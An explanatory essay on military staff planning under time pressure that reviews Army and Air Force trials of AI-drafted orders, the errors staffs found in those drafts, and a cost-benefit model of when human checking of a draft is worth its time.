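# Planning Time Pressure and the Decision to Leave AI-Drafted Staff Work Unchecked

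## How much time does a staff have to plan, and what must it check?

Military planning turns a mission into instructions that units can carry out, nearly always against a deadline. In a headquarters at battalion level or above, the commander makes the decisions, and a staff of officers and senior enlisted soldiers collects information, works out options, writes the orders and tracks the operation once it begins. Staffs have started to hand some of the writing to language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model returns a draft within minutes, but checking it against the facts takes time from a schedule that was already short. The staff may instead send the draft on unchecked and use the time for other work.

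Most of the evidence on planning time is American because the US Army publishes its planning methods in detail, along with much criticism of how its own units use them.

### What a staff produces

A staff divides its work by field. The intelligence section studies the enemy and the ground, the operations section plans and runs the fight, the logistics section handles supply and transport, and smaller sections cover fields such as signals and personnel. Each section keeps a staff estimate, an assessment of the situation in its field and how that situation affects the possible courses of action. A logistics estimate lists the fuel and ammunition on hand, the expected consumption, the assumptions behind those figures, and a conclusion about which courses of action the supply system can support. Staffs update their estimates during an operation, and the Army then calls them running estimates.

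The operation order is the main document a headquarters sends to subordinate units. It has five paragraphs: the situation (enemy, friendly forces, terrain), the mission in a sentence, the execution (who does what, where and when), sustainment, and command and signal. In a large headquarters, annexes add the detail for artillery, engineers, medical evacuation and other functions. There are also two shorter types of order. A warning order gives notice of a coming operation so that units can begin to prepare before the full order is ready. A fragmentary order changes an order already issued.

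Most American staffs from battalion upwards write these documents by way of the military decision-making process, or MDMP. Companies and platoons have no staff and use a simpler method, the troop leading procedures. The MDMP has seven steps:

1. Receipt of mission: the staff takes in the order from the headquarters above, sets a timeline and sends a first warning order.
2. Mission analysis: the staff works out what the order requires, what the enemy and the ground allow, and which part will be hardest.
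3. Course of action development: the staff devises one or more ways of doing the job.
4. Course of action analysis, or wargaming: the staff plays each course through against the enemy's likely moves and records who must do what, and when.
5. Course of action comparison: the staff scores the surviving courses against criteria that it fixed earlier.
6. Course of action approval: the commander picks one, often with changes.
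7. Orders production, dissemination and transition: the staff writes and issues the order and hands the plan to the people who will run the operation.

Field Manual 5-0, *Planning and Orders Production*, is the Army's planning handbook, and its current edition dates from November 2024. In *Planning* (2025), Pitts, a retired colonel who teaches tactics at the Army's staff college, cites the previous edition, from May 2022, for giving 30 percent of the available time to mission analysis, 20 percent to developing courses of action, and the rest to the other five steps. A staff with 24 hours would therefore spend 7.2 hours on mission analysis and 4.8 on courses of action, leaving 12 hours for everything else, including wargaming, comparison, approval, writing and any review of the finished order.

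### One-third for the headquarters, two-thirds for everyone below

Those 24 hours are only part of the time before an operation. Under the one-third/two-thirds rule, a headquarters uses at most a third of that time for its own planning and leaves the rest for its subordinates to plan and prepare. The rule is a firm guideline: in *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning*, written for the Center for Army Lessons Learned, Perez (2025) tells leaders to follow it as closely as they can and does not accept a shortage of time as an excuse. The U.S. Army's *Staff Processes in LSCO Part III* (2026), a paper on division planning in large-scale combat operations (LSCO), has divisions issue their orders by the same rule.

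Suppose a brigade, a formation of several thousand soldiers, receives its mission 72 hours before the operation starts. It uses 24 hours to plan and leaves 48 for its battalions. Each battalion uses a third of those 48 hours, each company a third of what its battalion leaves, and each platoon of 30 or 40 soldiers a third of what its company leaves. The right-hand column shows the same sequence when the brigade runs over and uses 36 hours.

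| Who uses the time | Brigade takes 24 hours | Brigade takes 36 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Brigade | 24.0 | 36.0 |
| Battalion | 16.0 | 12.0 |
| Company | 10.7 | 8.0 |
| Platoon | 7.1 | 5.3 |
| Left for squads and crews | 14.2 | 10.7 |

Each level passes on two-thirds of the time it receives, so after four levels the squads that will do the fighting have (2/3)⁴ of the original time, or about a fifth. If the brigade takes half of 72 hours instead of a third, it passes down 36 hours instead of 48, and every level below loses a quarter of its time. One extra hour at brigade takes 20 minutes from the battalion, about 13 from the company, 9 from the platoon and 18 from the squads. If the brigade spends that hour checking a draft, the harm to those units depends on what they would have done with the lost minutes.

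Good units use warning orders and parallel planning so that each level can start before the one above has finished, though the table makes planning look sequential. A staff following the MDMP normally sends one warning order on receipt of the mission, another after mission analysis and a third once the commander has chosen a course of action. Each tells subordinates enough to start work such as moving vehicles, studying the ground or rehearsing. A battalion that hears of its task in the first hour can do useful work while the brigade plans for another 23 hours. For divisions in heavy fighting, the trainers who wrote the U.S. Army paper recommend giving the first warning order verbally and merging the second and third. They want the merged order to have enough detail for units to plan in parallel and to request supporting effects, such as artillery or air strikes, 72 to 96 hours ahead.

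In parallel planning, subordinates act on a warning order straight away. A mistake in that order, whether a person or an AI drafted it, starts wasting their time hours before the full order is ready for review.

### How often units keep to the rule

The evidence here is mostly trainers' judgement. Observers at the Army's combat training centers, where units fight a practice enemy, have long complained that units manage planning time badly. *Develop and Complete Plans or Orders*, a set of observers' notes from about 1995, records that most units failed to manage their time properly even though commanders and staffs acknowledged the rule that subordinates should get two-thirds of it. A little later, McCarthy, an officer at the Joint Readiness Training Center, described in *Time Starts Now!* units that wasted so much time after receiving the order to defend that their companies and platoons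 had to rush to prepare their positions. Thirty years on, Pitts writes that the staffs he observed had usually just formed and were on their first or second attempt at the military decision-making process (MDMP), and that their inefficiency consistently left subordinates less than two-thirds of the available time.

These sources don't establish how often staffs run late. Observers look for faults, and new staffs at a training center are probably slower than a staff that has worked together for a year. Still, reports across three decades describe the same problem, and none describes staffs finishing early. Inexperience is a large part of the explanation. *Building a Unit Planning Standard Operating Procedure (PSOP)* (Scott, 2024) describes battalion planners as young and inexperienced, under executive and operations officers who are often new to leading a staff through the process. *Military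 Decision-Making Process* (Kuczynski, 2023) reports that units do better when they train the process hard beforehand.

Not every poor plan is due to a lack of time. Pitts watched an airborne battalion whose order for seizing an airfield described the parachute drop in detail, then gave little more than a route to the airfield and a circle around it. The staff had written the order weeks in advance. In the review, he had them draw the plan they wished they had used, and they produced a much better one in 15 minutes.

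### When there is no time for seven steps

The MDMP is slow, and the Army has long heard this complaint. *Bridging the Chasm* (Ike, 2014), a staff college monograph, describes criticism from around 2000, when officers and researchers called the process cumbersome and rigid and objected that it tested one plan against one set of conditions. Between 2005 and 2012 the Army responded in part with the rapid decision-making and synchronization process (RDSP), which staffs use during execution, when events have departed from an existing order.

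The Lightning Press' *Rapid Decision-Making and Synchronization Process (RDSP)*, an extract from a commercial handbook of Army doctrine, divides the process into five steps. First, the staff compares the current situation with the order, using running estimates to spot differences. Second, it determines what decision the difference requires. Third, it develops a course of action, or the commander describes one. Fourth, it refines and validates the course of action. Fifth, it implements the change, normally with a fragmentary order.

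In the fourth step, the current operations cell checks whether the new course of action is feasible (the unit has the means), suitable (it achieves the purpose within the commander's intent) and acceptable (the result is worth the losses and resources it requires). If the course passes, the staff adjusts artillery, supply and everything else to fit.

Under the MDMP, a staff looks for the best plan it can find by developing several and comparing them against set criteria. Under the RDSP, it looks for an effective plan in time to use it, and accepts one that passes the three tests, without asking whether a better one exists. Much of the analysis may stay in people's heads. The RDSP is sensible when the enemy is moving, because even a very good order is useless if it arrives too late. But it removes the comparison stage, where the staff might have noticed a weak assumption, so nearly all mistakes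 have to be caught in the fourth step.

Staffs often skip that kind of work. The trainers who observe division staffs in the Army's large command post exercises match "refine and validate" to the wargaming step of the MDMP, and they report in the U.S. Army paper that in most exercises divisions do not wargame at all. The planners publish a conceptual plan without refining it, and the units fight from products that lack the detail they need to coordinate. The trainers are promoting a remedy, a dedicated working group for the next fight, which may lead them to overstate the problem. They also describe a shortage of people. By its manning table, a division has nine people in its plans cell and five in its future operations cell, and during one fight they must prepare the next two. In June 1944 the 9th Infantry Division reached the west coast of the Cotentin peninsula on the 18th and attacked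 north towards Cherbourg on the 19th, a pace the paper presents as typical of large-scale war.

Lower down, the hours shrink further. Perez contrasts the four to eight hours that leaders get for planning exercises in Army schools with the one to two hours they get in the field, where a fragmentary order arrives while they are short of sleep and unsure of the enemy. His advice is for companies and platoons, which have no staff, so it shows the far end of the squeeze rather than a brigade's normal day. He works through a company commander with three hours until his unit moves, and so one hour to plan:

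- five minutes to confirm the mission and send a warning order by radio
- 25 minutes for a tentative plan
- 20 minutes to complete it with the other leaders
- 10 minutes to issue the order.

The platoons start rehearsing after the fifth minute, so they have 175 minutes to prepare instead of 120. Perez sets aside no time for review. The closest thing to it comes at the start of the last ten minutes, when the commander takes an update from his leaders before he speaks, in case someone has misunderstood something or failed to report it. The schedule works only because the unit has already rehearsed its standard formations and the order can be very short.

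### How a language model drafts, and how the draft goes wrong

A language model is a program trained on an enormous quantity of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. A planner gives it the higher headquarters' order, some notes and a template, and it generates the draft piece by piece, each piece a likely continuation of everything before it. Further training steers the output towards what users find helpful, and current systems can also search files or run calculations along the way. The result often reads like the work of a competent staff officer.

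An AI draft can read as if it were correct and still be wrong, because a model writes likely text, which is not always true. A start time in the correct format fits the sentence whether or not the time is right. If the planner's notes give no fuel figure, the model is still likely to put a plausible one in the sustainment paragraph. If the file holds both the original order and a fragmentary order that moved a boundary, the old boundary may turn up in the draft. Search tools and calculators remove some of these errors, but they cannot supply information that no document contains. Pitts describes a defence in which the enemy sat at an obstacle for 20 minutes, unobserved, and then went around it. The commander exclaimed afterwards that he had known they would, but he had told nobody, so a model would have had no more information than his staff did.

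The weak points in a human draft tend to be visible. A tired captain leaves a blank, writes "to be confirmed", or produces a vague paragraph on a subject he does not understand. Perez uses this when he tells leaders to keep every part of the order in their personal template, so that any omission is at least deliberate. A model filling in the same template tends to put something under every heading, so the blank that would have prompted a question may not be there. The planner can instruct the model to mark missing information, which helps, but he cannot count on it to do so every time.

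### What a check consists of

Checking a draft means comparing it with its sources, a calculation or an independent judgement before relying on it. Reading it only to see whether it makes sense is a much weaker check, because the reader will miss errors that are plausible in context.

To compare a draft with its sources, the staff reads it beside the higher headquarters' order, the latest fragmentary orders and the units' status reports, and confirms that tasks, times, boundaries and quantities agree. The work is dull and needs little expertise. Checking a single start time takes a minute, but checking a full order with annexes can take hours.

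Calculation can catch errors that checking a draft against its sources cannot. For example, a movement table sets out which unit uses which road and when. If 60 vehicles travel 45 kilometres at 30 kilometres an hour, 100 metres apart, the first arrives after 90 minutes. The column is about six kilometres long, so the last vehicle arrives 12 minutes later. If the draft has the next unit enter the far end of that road at the 90-minute mark, the two units will collide, even though each line of the table looks reasonable on its own. The calculation is quick, but it depends on the figure of 60 vehicles, which staff can check only against the unit's own report.

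Finding some errors requires knowledge of the subject. As a young tank company commander, Pitts was shown on the map the position from which his tanks were to support an attack with their fire. He saw at once that a large hill stood between that position and the objective, and said so. Comparing documents would not have revealed the error, because the order was consistent with itself. It also matters that the checker is independent. The trainers in the U.S. Army paper prefer to pass a plan from one cell to another because the receiving team sees gaps that the plan's makers no longer notice. They say a proper face-to-face handover takes 15 minutes.

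A check can also be a mere formality. Pitts says that wargames usually happen in the middle of the night and that participants soon answer "no change" to each turn. He recommends that someone ask "Are you sure?" and name a specific worry. Orders production has a similar weakness. The division trainers describe staff sections dropping their files into a shared folder, where one planner compiles them, fills in some blanks and publishes the order. They want the operations chief, whose name is on the order, to review it first. If a language model replaced the planner, the process would run faster, but still nobody would have read the whole order.

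An error that the staff misses may still be found later, but the later it is found, the more trouble it causes. In Pitts's account, a gap that the commander notices at the course of action briefing matters little, one found when subordinates brief the plan back is inconvenient, and one found at the rehearsal is awkward, though a fragmentary order can still fix it. If no one has noticed the gap by then, the unit discovers it in combat. Pitts saw a battalion finish its rehearsal for a night attack in which four companies were to follow the same route. One company commander asked who would go first. The senior officers had not considered this, so they made up an answer on the spot and left. The four company commanders stayed behind to resolve the plan's other gaps among themselves, and none of their decisions reached the headquarters that had written the order.

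## What has AI drafting gained for staffs, and what errors came with it?

In April 2026 the 3rd Mobile Brigade of the 101st Airborne Division used language models in a training exercise at the Joint Readiness Training Center in Louisiana. Three captions on the brigade staff, Lajeunesse, Palazini and Tulskie, described the planning in an article for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point. Their commander, Colonel Ryan Bell, answered reporters' questions in June, and *3rd Mobile Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division Continuous Transformation* (Wright, 2026) contains the transcript. The two accounts cover the planning from mission to finished order, whereas most other trials cover a single step.

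### Three brigade orders in 23 hours each

Twelve hours into one planning cycle, the lead plans officer stood at the map and talked through a defence for 20 minutes. He covered the terrain, routes, objectives and phase lines, which are lines on the map that units use to coordinate movement. The intelligence and artillery officers added details. A transcription tool recorded the discussion, and 30 minutes later the staff had a first draft of the brigade order in the Army's format.

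The staff also used AI for clerical work, including pulling tasks, limits and deadlines from the division's order, filling in the first version of the mission analysis, and updating timelines and matrices whenever the plan changed. The executive officer used a tool to write awkward questions for the staff, such as what happens to the artillery plan if the main attack breaks through 30 minutes early. The planners did not use AI to develop courses of action because, according to Bell, language models "don't really understand three-dimensional space". The plans officer instead worked out the concept by hand with the commander and the operations officer.

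The captains report that the brigade produced three complete orders in about 23 hours each, which kept it within the one-third/two-thirds rule. They say the first warning order went out within an hour after the division's order arrived, and Bell says it took under half an hour. According to Bell, the time saved went into wargaming, which averaged a little over four hours, enough to play through several variations of the plan. That is a gain, since staffs usually skip wargaming, according to the division trainers.

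Bell's largest claim was about the defence. He said brigades at the training center normally publish their order at about the time the enemy's reconnaissance arrives, but "Ours was done 72 hours ahead of time." A Breaking Defense reporter, in *Army Air Assault brigade found AI tools ill-suited to tactical planning*, took him to mean that the battalions had finished their own plans and defences by then. In the transcript he seems to be talking about the brigade's order. He goes on to describe the battalions planning, laying all their planned obstacles, rehearsing and then adding more, so they probably had the 72 hours for all of this. If that order also took 23 hours, the brigade used 23 of 95 hours, a little under a quarter.

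The captains report that the drafts contained wrong unit designations, inverted phase lines, and time-distance calculations that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. A column driving at 30 kilometres an hour covers 15 kilometres in 30 minutes. The drafts also included plausible but invented names for control measures, the lines, points and areas that an order marks on the map. The captains think that any one of these errors in a published order could have led a unit to miss a linkup or fire on its own side. The section chiefs caught them because they refused to treat AI output as validated. The captains want other brigades to name a validator for each type of product before they adopt the tools.

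Most of the errors on that list could be found by comparing the draft with the division's order, and the rest by a calculation. None is a mistake of tactical judgement. There may have been few of those to find, because people had supplied the tactics. The section chiefs may also have caught the easy errors and missed some hard ones, since the captains could list only errors that somebody had noticed.

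The captains give no error count, so nobody can calculate an error rate per page or per order, and they had no comparison brigade. The staff had spent a year working AI into its planning, and Bell says the enemy never located either of his command posts, so his planners could work without interruption. Both would also have helped a staff that wrote everything by hand. The captains do not say how many hours the section chiefs spent checking. The first draft was ready about 13 hours into a 23-hour cycle, which left about ten hours for review, corrections, approval and everything else.

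Other units' reports also leave out the time spent refining AI drafts. In *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge* (Moore, 2026), the division's chief logistics officer says that AI first drafts of operation orders cut preparation by roughly five days. A division operations officer says the final products still need human refinement, but neither officer says how many hours that takes.

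### Fourteen students against two

The Army's Command and General Staff College in Kansas ran a trial with a comparison group. Weist, an instructor there, and Kepley, a student with a degree in data science, describe it in *Enhancing Mission Analysis* (Small Wars Journal, 2026). Fourteen students did a mission analysis by the standard method. Two others built software agents, which here were language models with fixed instructions and a library of orders and doctrine. One agent produced running estimates and task lists, another covered intelligence, and a third combined their work into a timeline, a problem statement and a mission statement. A fourth turned all of this into a briefing without access to the original order.

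The 14 students took about five hours, although the parts that Weist and Kepley list (four and a half hours of analysis, half an hour of slides, half an hour of rehearsal) add up to five and a half. The two students with AI took two hours, an hour to set up the agents and an hour to generate the products. Weist and Kepley count this as a gain of three hours. In total labour, the 14 students spent about 70 student-hours and the two with AI spent four.

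They rated the AI briefing as 60 percent equivalent to the students' briefing, with 100 percent meaning an exact match. The rating rose to 90 percent when they excluded the slides that depend on maps and graphics. The intelligence section scored only 30 percent because the agent could describe an obstacle overlay but could not draw it. The briefing also lacked risk assessments, which Weist and Kepley attribute to a gap in their instructions to the agents.

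Equivalence is a poor measure of error. If both teams misread the same enemy position, the AI briefing still counts as a match, and it loses marks where it does better than the students. Weist and Kepley think it did better in places, finding its problem and mission statements clearer and more concise. They do not mention an independent scorer or say how many statements in the AI products were false.

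Checking time is missing here as well, but the figures allow an estimate of how much was available. If the 12 students whom the AI made unnecessary had spent the three saved hours checking its work, that would have been 36 student-hours of checking, and the briefing would still have been ready when the human one was. A headquarters that keeps its people and divides the checking among them has plenty of time. If it cuts its staff instead, the remaining two have six student-hours in the same period. Either way, the checkers would have to go back to the original order, because the fourth agent worked only from the other agents' output and could not have noticed that an estimate was wrong.

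### What a rerun can show

*Accelerating Decision-Making*, in Small Wars Journal, describes how Weist, Kepley and another student, Musgrove, also used a language model to referee a wargame. The staff entered its actions for each turn and the model decided the outcome. In the third turn, a friendly battalion of three companies had to hold more than five enemy companies in place. The model's result left the battalion with 75 percent of its combat power and the enemy with 40 percent.

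The staff thought this result was far too good and asked how the model had reached it. The answer cited the full support of artillery, attack aviation and close air support (aircraft striking near friendly troops). The planners had assumed, without saying so, that this support would have little effect, so they ran the turn again with weaker support.

| Artillery | Close air support | Friendly combat power left |
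|---|---|---|
| Effective | Effective | 75% |
| Effective | Marginal | 70% |
| Marginal | Effective | 65% |
| Marginal | Marginal | 55% |

The test proved only that the model was consistent, although Weist and his co-authors conclude that it proved the model's logic sound. The answers fall as the support weakens, and a model that gave the battalion more strength with less artillery would have failed. But the test could not detect a constant error. If the model overstated friendly strength by 20 points in every battle, the true figures would be 55, 50, 45 and 35, and the reruns would look exactly as they do in the table.

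All four figures come from the same model reading the same reference tables, so an error in either affects all of them. The trial gives a reason to suspect such an error. When the staff described every friendly action in detail for the first course of action, the results favoured friendly forces so consistently that people often had to step in. A shorter prompt gave outcomes that the staff found much more realistic, so the wording of a prompt could raise or lower the figures. Language models can also answer the same question differently on different runs. With only one result reported for each setting, the gap between 65 and 70 percent may be chance.

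The model's explanation doesn't settle the matter, because a model generates explanations the same way as any other text, and they may not match whatever produced the number. The staff could have worked out the losses by hand from the artillery tables, run the turn through a separate combat simulation, or asked officers who had not seen the answer for their own estimates. The authors say the model applied the tables correctly, but they don't describe anyone working through them. The rerun was still useful because it exposed an assumption the planners had not noticed.

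A later wargame at the college took repetition much further. Hauck (2026), in *US Army Command and General Staff College leads AI integration*, reports that on 12 November 2025 two groups totaling 32 students played nine turns at about 20 minutes each, while a dice-driven game averages about two turns a day. The students write in Small Wars Journal that the software ran hundreds of iterations inside each turn, and they estimate that the nine turns were equivalent to 900 played by hand. The iterations show how widely the model's answers vary, but they add little evidence about what a real enemy would do, because they all use the same model and data. In this trial, the students could keep up with the output because each turn produced only about a page and a half, which they reviewed before moving on.

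### Ten options in eight seconds

In an Air Force experiment in the summer of 2025, software produced ten courses of action in about eight seconds, while human crews produced three in about 16 minutes. The experiment, DASH-2, was the second in a series called Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Six company teams and one Air Force team had two weeks to build software that matches weapons and aircraft to targets. Major General Robert Claude gave the results to reporters, and they appear in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025).

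Some of the software's options would not have worked, and the general called their faults subtle. In one example he gives in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the software proposed a weapon with an infrared sensor for use in cloud and bad weather. A reader skimming the list would see a weapon that suited the target, and would find the fault only if they thought to check the weather.

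The official account is more favorable. In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, Henley says the software's accuracy was "on par" with the crews' and that, in one case, a single change to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70 percent to more than 90. Both accounts can be true because crews also make mistakes, but Henley gives no comparable figure for the crews.

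DASH-3 followed in September 2025. Operators from the United States, Canada and Britain competed against a new set of tools on planning problems ranging from airstrikes to a disabled ship adrift at sea. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the programme, says in Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the best tool produced courses of action in under a minute and that 97 percent were viable and tactically valid. The operators took around 19 minutes, and only 48 percent of their options met that standard.

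Ohlund added several caveats in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment*. The organisers deliberately chose problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under stress. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone worked from unclassified stand-ins for the real data. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand, and people forgot what they had read. The company behind the best tool had cleaned up every spreadsheet and converted the written guidance into a form its software could use. The 97 percent is the best tool's score, and Ohlund gives no scores for the others. He said no tool was ready for operational use, and that generating courses of action is one of 13 steps towards an executable plan.

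It is unclear whether any of these tools was a language model. Henley's account of DASH-2 mentions algorithms and microservices, which are small programs that each do one job. In her account of DASH-3, Ohlund names language models as a source of false output and says his team observed no such output, but he does not say which tools used a language model. The 97 percent is therefore weak evidence about a model that drafts an order. Software can test the known ranges, speeds and probabilities of success of a weapon and a target, but a paragraph on the commander's scheme of manoeuvre mostly has no such values to test.

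A staff that relies on its operators to reject the 3 percent of options that are bad depends on people who scored 48 percent when they wrote their own options for the same problems. Recognising a bad plan is probably easier than making a good one, but the published results do not cover how well the operators recognised bad plans.

Another experiment in May 2026 sped up decisions again, according to Ohlund. The Air Force was still analysing the data when Host (2026) reported this in July in *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Experiment*.

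### How much is there to check?

Henley reports that two companies in DASH-2 each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in one hour. At one minute per solution, checking 6,000 of them would take one person 100 hours, or twenty people five hours. A minute is optimistic if the checker has to look up the weather over each target.

No crew would check all 6,000 solutions. Collins (2026), in *How the US Air Force Is Building AI Into Battle Management*, writes that the software ranked each recommendation by the situation and the commander's intent. A crew could check the top three for each problem, 60 solutions in all, in an hour. The ranking would then rule out the other 5,940 with no human check. If the software ignores cloud when pairing weapons with targets, it may well ignore cloud when ranking the pairs, and the top three could all have the same fault.

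Bell's brigade had a similar problem with incoming reports. Its drone sensors generated over 25,000 spot reports, short messages about something seen on the ground, in ten days. That is about one every 35 seconds, so one person spending a minute on each could not have kept up, even working day and night. The intelligence section had built a bot to process them. According to DefenseScoop's *101st Airborne unit put ‘steel’ between soldiers and the breach* (2026), Bell put AI on the staffs because that was where the brigade could control it. With this many reports, control could only have meant checking a sample or the few reports on which a decision depended.

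Drafts can also get longer, which adds to the reading even when their number stays the same. In Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026), Weist describes a two-week exercise in which 61 students acted as a division staff and an AI system played the corps headquarters above them. Intelligence and executive summaries had rarely exceeded three pages in earlier years, but they averaged 20 with the AI. At two minutes a page, a three-page summary takes six minutes to read and a 20-page one takes 40, before anyone checks a fact. The AI was making up events for an exercise, so the trial did not test its accuracy on real ones. The organisers also fed its summaries back into the system as reference material, and by the third day it was projecting the enemy's moves five days ahead. In a real headquarters, reusing summaries this way would turn any uncaught error into a source for the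 next draft.

The Army's research laboratory claims the biggest time saving, for a planning tool called COA-GPT. According to *Data Analysis and Performance Evaluation of Simulation Deduction Based on LLMs* (2025), the tool uses language models to turn mission information, supplied as text or images, into courses of action within seconds. Soldiers worked with it at a large experiment in California in July 2026. In the U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026), the laboratory says the tool could compress planning "from days or hours to seconds", but gives no measured times or error rates. The tool may generate an option in seconds, but the staff must still find out whether the option works. The laboratory leaves the effect of AI on the staff's traditional responsibilities to future research.

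### Help where the staff knows least

In Weist's exercise, the corps headquarters was run by a single medical service officer with limited experience of targeting or of planning intelligence collection. Weist considers it a success that the AI let this officer produce guidance across several fields, but the officer's inexperience would have made it hard to tell good guidance from bad.

Students at the Marine Corps Command and Staff College turned to AI for the same reason. Chapa and Cantu (2025), in *Human-Machine Planning*, report that a small number of students had a language model in four of the college's five planning exercises in 2024–25. They used it mostly in mission analysis, and more readily outside their own specialities. An Army artillery officer said he was much keener to use it when the exercise made him a sustainment or information planner. Students working in their own field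 often found that its answers added nothing. Chapa and Cantu relied on surveys and usage records, and they give no planning times or error rates. Still, their findings suggest a problem with relying on users to catch mistakes, since students were readier to use the model on subjects they knew less well.

Some errors are predictable enough for a staff to look for them. Wilcox and Pfaff (2025), in *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fighter*, describe a week-long war game in May 2025 in which the Army War College used Donovan, a commercial generative AI system. Donovan could not do calculations, so when a planner asked for a movement time, it generated a guess from its database. It also could not handle geography, which made its movement tables even less reliable. These faults remained because the licence contract did not pay for further development.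 Wilcox and Pfaff give no error rates either. The inability to calculate probably also explains the wrong march times in Louisiana a year later, although the captains do not say whether their tools could run calculations.

### What the saved hours consist of

An officer who writes a logistics paragraph himself has to look up the fuel figure, so some of the checking happens as he writes. When a model writes the paragraph, checking the figure becomes a separate task that needs its own time. Part of the time savings reported in these trials is therefore work the staff has postponed. The size of that part is unknown because the trials measured drafting time but not checking time.

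Suppose a section needs six hours to write an annex by hand and a model drafts one in 30 minutes. These figures are invented, but the result is not sensitive to them. The section saves five and a half hours if it doesn't check the draft, three and a half if it spends two hours checking, and only 30 minutes if it spends five hours on a full comparison with the sources. The saving depends far more on the length of the check than on the speed of the model, and a staff saves the most time by skipping the check.

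The Louisiana rotation is the best evidence that a staff can check its drafts and still finish on time. The section chiefs found the errors, and the orders went out in 23 hours. But this evidence is one brigade's report on itself, from planning cycles that left about ten hours after the first draft. A staff that has to issue a fragmentary order within the hour would not have that time. Even in Louisiana, the hours that section chiefs spent checking phase lines and march times came out of the same 23 hours as the wargame, and any overrun would have cut into the battalions' 72 hours.

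## When is skipping a check the better choice?

When a model drafts the movement table, the staff has to decide whether to spend an hour checking it. The section chiefs in Louisiana could have put that hour into the wargame instead, or used it to publish the order earlier. Checking is the better choice when the errors it is likely to catch would cost more than the hour is worth elsewhere. Six quantities enter the comparison:

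- p, the chance that the draft contains a consequential error, meaning one that would cost the units something if they acted on it
- t, the hours the check takes
- d, the chance that the check catches the error if there is one
- L, the loss if the error goes uncaught
- r, the cost of repairing the error once the staff has found it
- v, the value of an hour in its best other use.

The losses and the time need a common unit. The battalion-hour will do, meaning one battalion losing one hour of preparation.

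If the staff releases the draft unchecked, its expected loss is p × L. If it checks, it pays v × t whatever it finds. It then has a chance p × d of finding an error and paying r, and a chance p × (1 − d) of missing one and paying L after all. The expected cost of checking is therefore v × t + p × d × r + p × (1 − d) × L. Subtracting this from p × L leaves p × d × (L − r) − v × t, so the staff should check when

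p × d × (L − r) > v × t.

The left side is the value of the check and the right side is its opportunity cost. Solving for p gives the break-even error rate, v × t / (d × (L − r)). If the staff has reason to believe that the draft's error rate is lower than this, skipping the check is defensible. If repairing an error would be as great a loss as the error itself, as happens when the vehicles are already on the road, the check has no value, however good the checker is.

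### A movement table

In this example, which uses invented figures, a brigade has an AI-drafted movement table for three battalions. Checking the table delays the order by 20 minutes, so the three battalions together lose one battalion-hour. The chance of a consequential error is 0.1, the check catches nine errors in ten, and a repair takes one battalion-hour.

Suppose an uncaught error would put two battalions on the same road at the same time and lose 20 battalion-hours. Checking would save an expected 0.1 × 0.9 × 19 = 1.71 battalion-hours, which is more than the check takes, so the staff should check. If the error would only leave one battalion waiting at the roadside and lose 8 battalion-hours, the expected saving falls to 0.63 and the staff should skip the check. Checking breaks even at an error rate of about 6 percent in the first case and 16 percent in the second.

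If the value of time triples, perhaps because the enemy has moved early and the battalions are still digging in, the check uses three battalion-hours and is worth doing only when L exceeds about 34.

Skipping a check can be the right decision even when the table turns out to be wrong. If ten of 100 tables are bad and each bad table released leads to a loss of 8 battalion-hours, a staff that never checks loses 80 battalion-hours. A staff that checks every table uses 100 on checking and 9 on repairs, and loses 8 to the one error it misses, for a total of 117. The staff that never checks does better, though it has ten failures to explain instead of one. If the loss per bad table is 20, the totals are 200 and 129, and the staff that checks does better.

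### What the hour would otherwise buy

In the example, every hour of delay counts as a full battalion-hour lost, which is often too much. A battalion with a good warning order loses only the work that depends on the missing table. If the planner checks the table while someone else finishes another annex, the order goes out no later and the check takes only the planner's own time. If he has nothing else useful to do, even a check with a small chance of finding anything is worth making.

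An hour's check may take an hour from the wargame as well as delay the plan by an hour, because the officer who can judge whether a route is passable is probably the one the wargame needs. Some hours also matter more than others. A battalion with 48 hours may spend the first waiting for people to arrive, while the last may be the only one left for a daylight rehearsal. An average value per hour hides this difference, so a staff should ask which later activity it would have to cut to make time for the check.

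The battalions' hours also belong in v, just as their losses belong in L. The staff can easily overlook those hours because the battalions are not in the room when the brigade decides to take another 20 minutes, even though the delay affects them most.

### Older versions of the calculation

In decision theory, the value of information is the most a person would give up to learn something before deciding. Robert Schlaifer and Howard Raiffa popularised this kind of calculation in the 1960s. Information has this value only if it could change the decision. A perfect check of the movement table, with d equal to 1, would be worth p × (L − r), or 1.9 battalion-hours in the costlier case. A real check misses some errors, so it is worth less.

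Defence analysts have used the idea before. In *A Value for Information*, a paper the CIA has since declassified, Oldham asked whether it was worth more to know the exact number of Soviet intercontinental missiles or of Soviet missile interceptors. He wanted a method for deciding which intelligence collection systems to buy.

W. Edwards Deming's rule for factory inspection is even closer to the staff's decision. It compares the cost of inspecting a part with the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) explains that a factory should inspect every part if the share of defective parts is above the ratio of the first cost to the second, and none if it is below. In one of Deming's examples, a television maker paid $0.30 to test each circuit, and a bad circuit cost $30 to put right, so the break-even share was 1 percent.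 Only 0.015 percent of the circuits were bad, but the company tested them all and wasted nearly $18 on each set. In another example, a department store could inspect a transaction for $0.25, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. The break-even rate was 0.05 percent and the actual rate was 0.1 percent, so full inspection saved money.

Deming's rule assumes that a final test will reveal every defect before the product leaves the factory. A brigade's rehearsal reveals only some errors, and the rest appear during the operation, so L is much harder to estimate than the cost of repairing a television.

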